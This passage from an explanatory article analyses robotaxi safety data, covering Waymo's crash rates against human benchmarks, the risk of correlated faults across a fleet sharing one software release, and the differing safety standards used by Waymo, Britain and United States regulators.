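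Jang's method doesn't need mileage, so it can include every operator. Without Waymo's cars, automated cars still hit the vehicle in front only about 14 times for every 100 times they were hit, with an interval of 0 to 45. Many of the remaining cars belonged to Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis. Federal data can also mislead. Companies often tow a robotaxi because its software won't restart, so a tow is a poor measure of damage. Cruise listed a remote operator for its driverless cars, while Waymo listed none, so a researcher who selected only "none" would get almost entirely Waymo crashes.

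### Why rare failures continue as the average improves

Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 0.011 per million miles, or one every 23 weeks at 4 million miles a week. A fleet driving a hundred times as far each week at the same crash rate would be involved in about four a week, or between one and thirteen given the uncertainty. Human drivers covering that distance would be involved in about 85. The larger fleet would therefore prevent about 80 serious crashes a week, but would still be involved in more each week than the three Waymo has had so far.

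Other people would cause many of those crashes. Waymo does not publish fault, but its injury crashes by type give an indication.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
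| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and have fallen much less than the others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports from the IIHS study that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A better controller can avoid some of these crashes by braking earlier or more gently, but it can't control whether the driver behind is watching the road.

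The crashes the controller causes may be more clustered than human ones, because cars in a fleet share the same software. If 1,000 drivers each meet the same awkward junction, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, there will be about ten mistakes. Now suppose a fleet's software has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that makes every car get that junction wrong. The expected number of mistakes over 1,000 encounters is still ten, but the actual number is either none or 1,000. Real faults seldom cause a mistake at every encounter, but seven Waymos drove into the same set of construction lanes in one day.

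This also weakens the statistics, because the Poisson interval treats crashes as independent. If one fault typically caused three serious crashes, Waymo's three might amount to a single event, and the upper limit would rise from 8.8 crashes to about 17, still about 70 per cent below the benchmark. Nothing suggests that the three are related, since one happened in Phoenix and two in the Bay Area, but a fleet could have an excellent record until a bad software release reached every car.

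How quickly engineers would notice a more dangerous release depends on how much worse it is and what they count. If a release raised Waymo's serious crash rate to the human level, the fleet would have about 0.86 such crashes a week, and the chance of seeing none in four weeks would be only 3 per cent. If it doubled the present rate, serious crashes would rise from about two a year to between four and five, and engineers could mistake the increase for chance for years. Minor injuries are more common, so a doubling would be easier to detect. The count would rise from about 11 to 21 in four weeks, which engineers would probably notice. But a fault that is dangerous only in deep water might cause no minor injuries before a serious one.

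A controller can be safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that hardly any human would make. Over 100 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about 21 serious crashes, many involving drink, speed or distraction. A controller that prevented 20 of them and caused one of a new kind would reduce the total by 90 per cent. In the new crash, for example, the car might pull over with a person underneath it. The people hurt might not have been in any of the 20 prevented crashes, so the lower total would not show whether the company had treated them fairly.

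### How safe is safe enough

The simplest standard is that the controller should be safer than human drivers on average. If a fleet replaced driving that kills 100 people a year, cars that were 20 per cent safer would save 20 lives a year while engineers worked on something better. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that starting early may help the cars improve faster through use. It also warns that the public reaction to a crash by an immature system could be strong enough to stop the industry. Waymo comfortably meets the average standard for injuries on city streets. But a company can meet this standard while exposing one group, such as children getting off buses, to more danger than before.

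Waymo uses a different standard for its own decisions, the absence of unreasonable risk. Its engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and set a criterion for each. Before a release, they assemble the evidence in a document called a safety case. Waymo says it uses crash statistics to check this process after deployment, not to establish that the cars are safe enough. Under this standard, passing a loading school bus counts as a failure even if nobody is hurt and the average safety record is excellent. But the company chooses the criteria, and "unreasonable" has no fixed numerical definition, so the standard depends heavily on who reviews those criteria.

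Britain has chosen a third standard, the careful and competent human driver. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least that level of safety. This is more demanding than matching the average for all drivers, which includes drunk drivers. In 2025 the government said it intended to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

Applying the British standard means deciding what a careful and competent driver would have done and when the comparison starts. A controller may brake sooner than a competent human once a person appears, but still have been going faster than a careful driver would have. NHTSA is examining this question of speed in Santa Monica. A fair test therefore has to include the controller's choice of speed before the person appears.

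The United States has no single standard of this kind. Federal vehicle rules have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags and left driving ability to the states. NHTSA regulates automated cars mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can be stricter. California ordered Waymo off its freeways because of one specific hazard to road workers, even though Waymo had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets.
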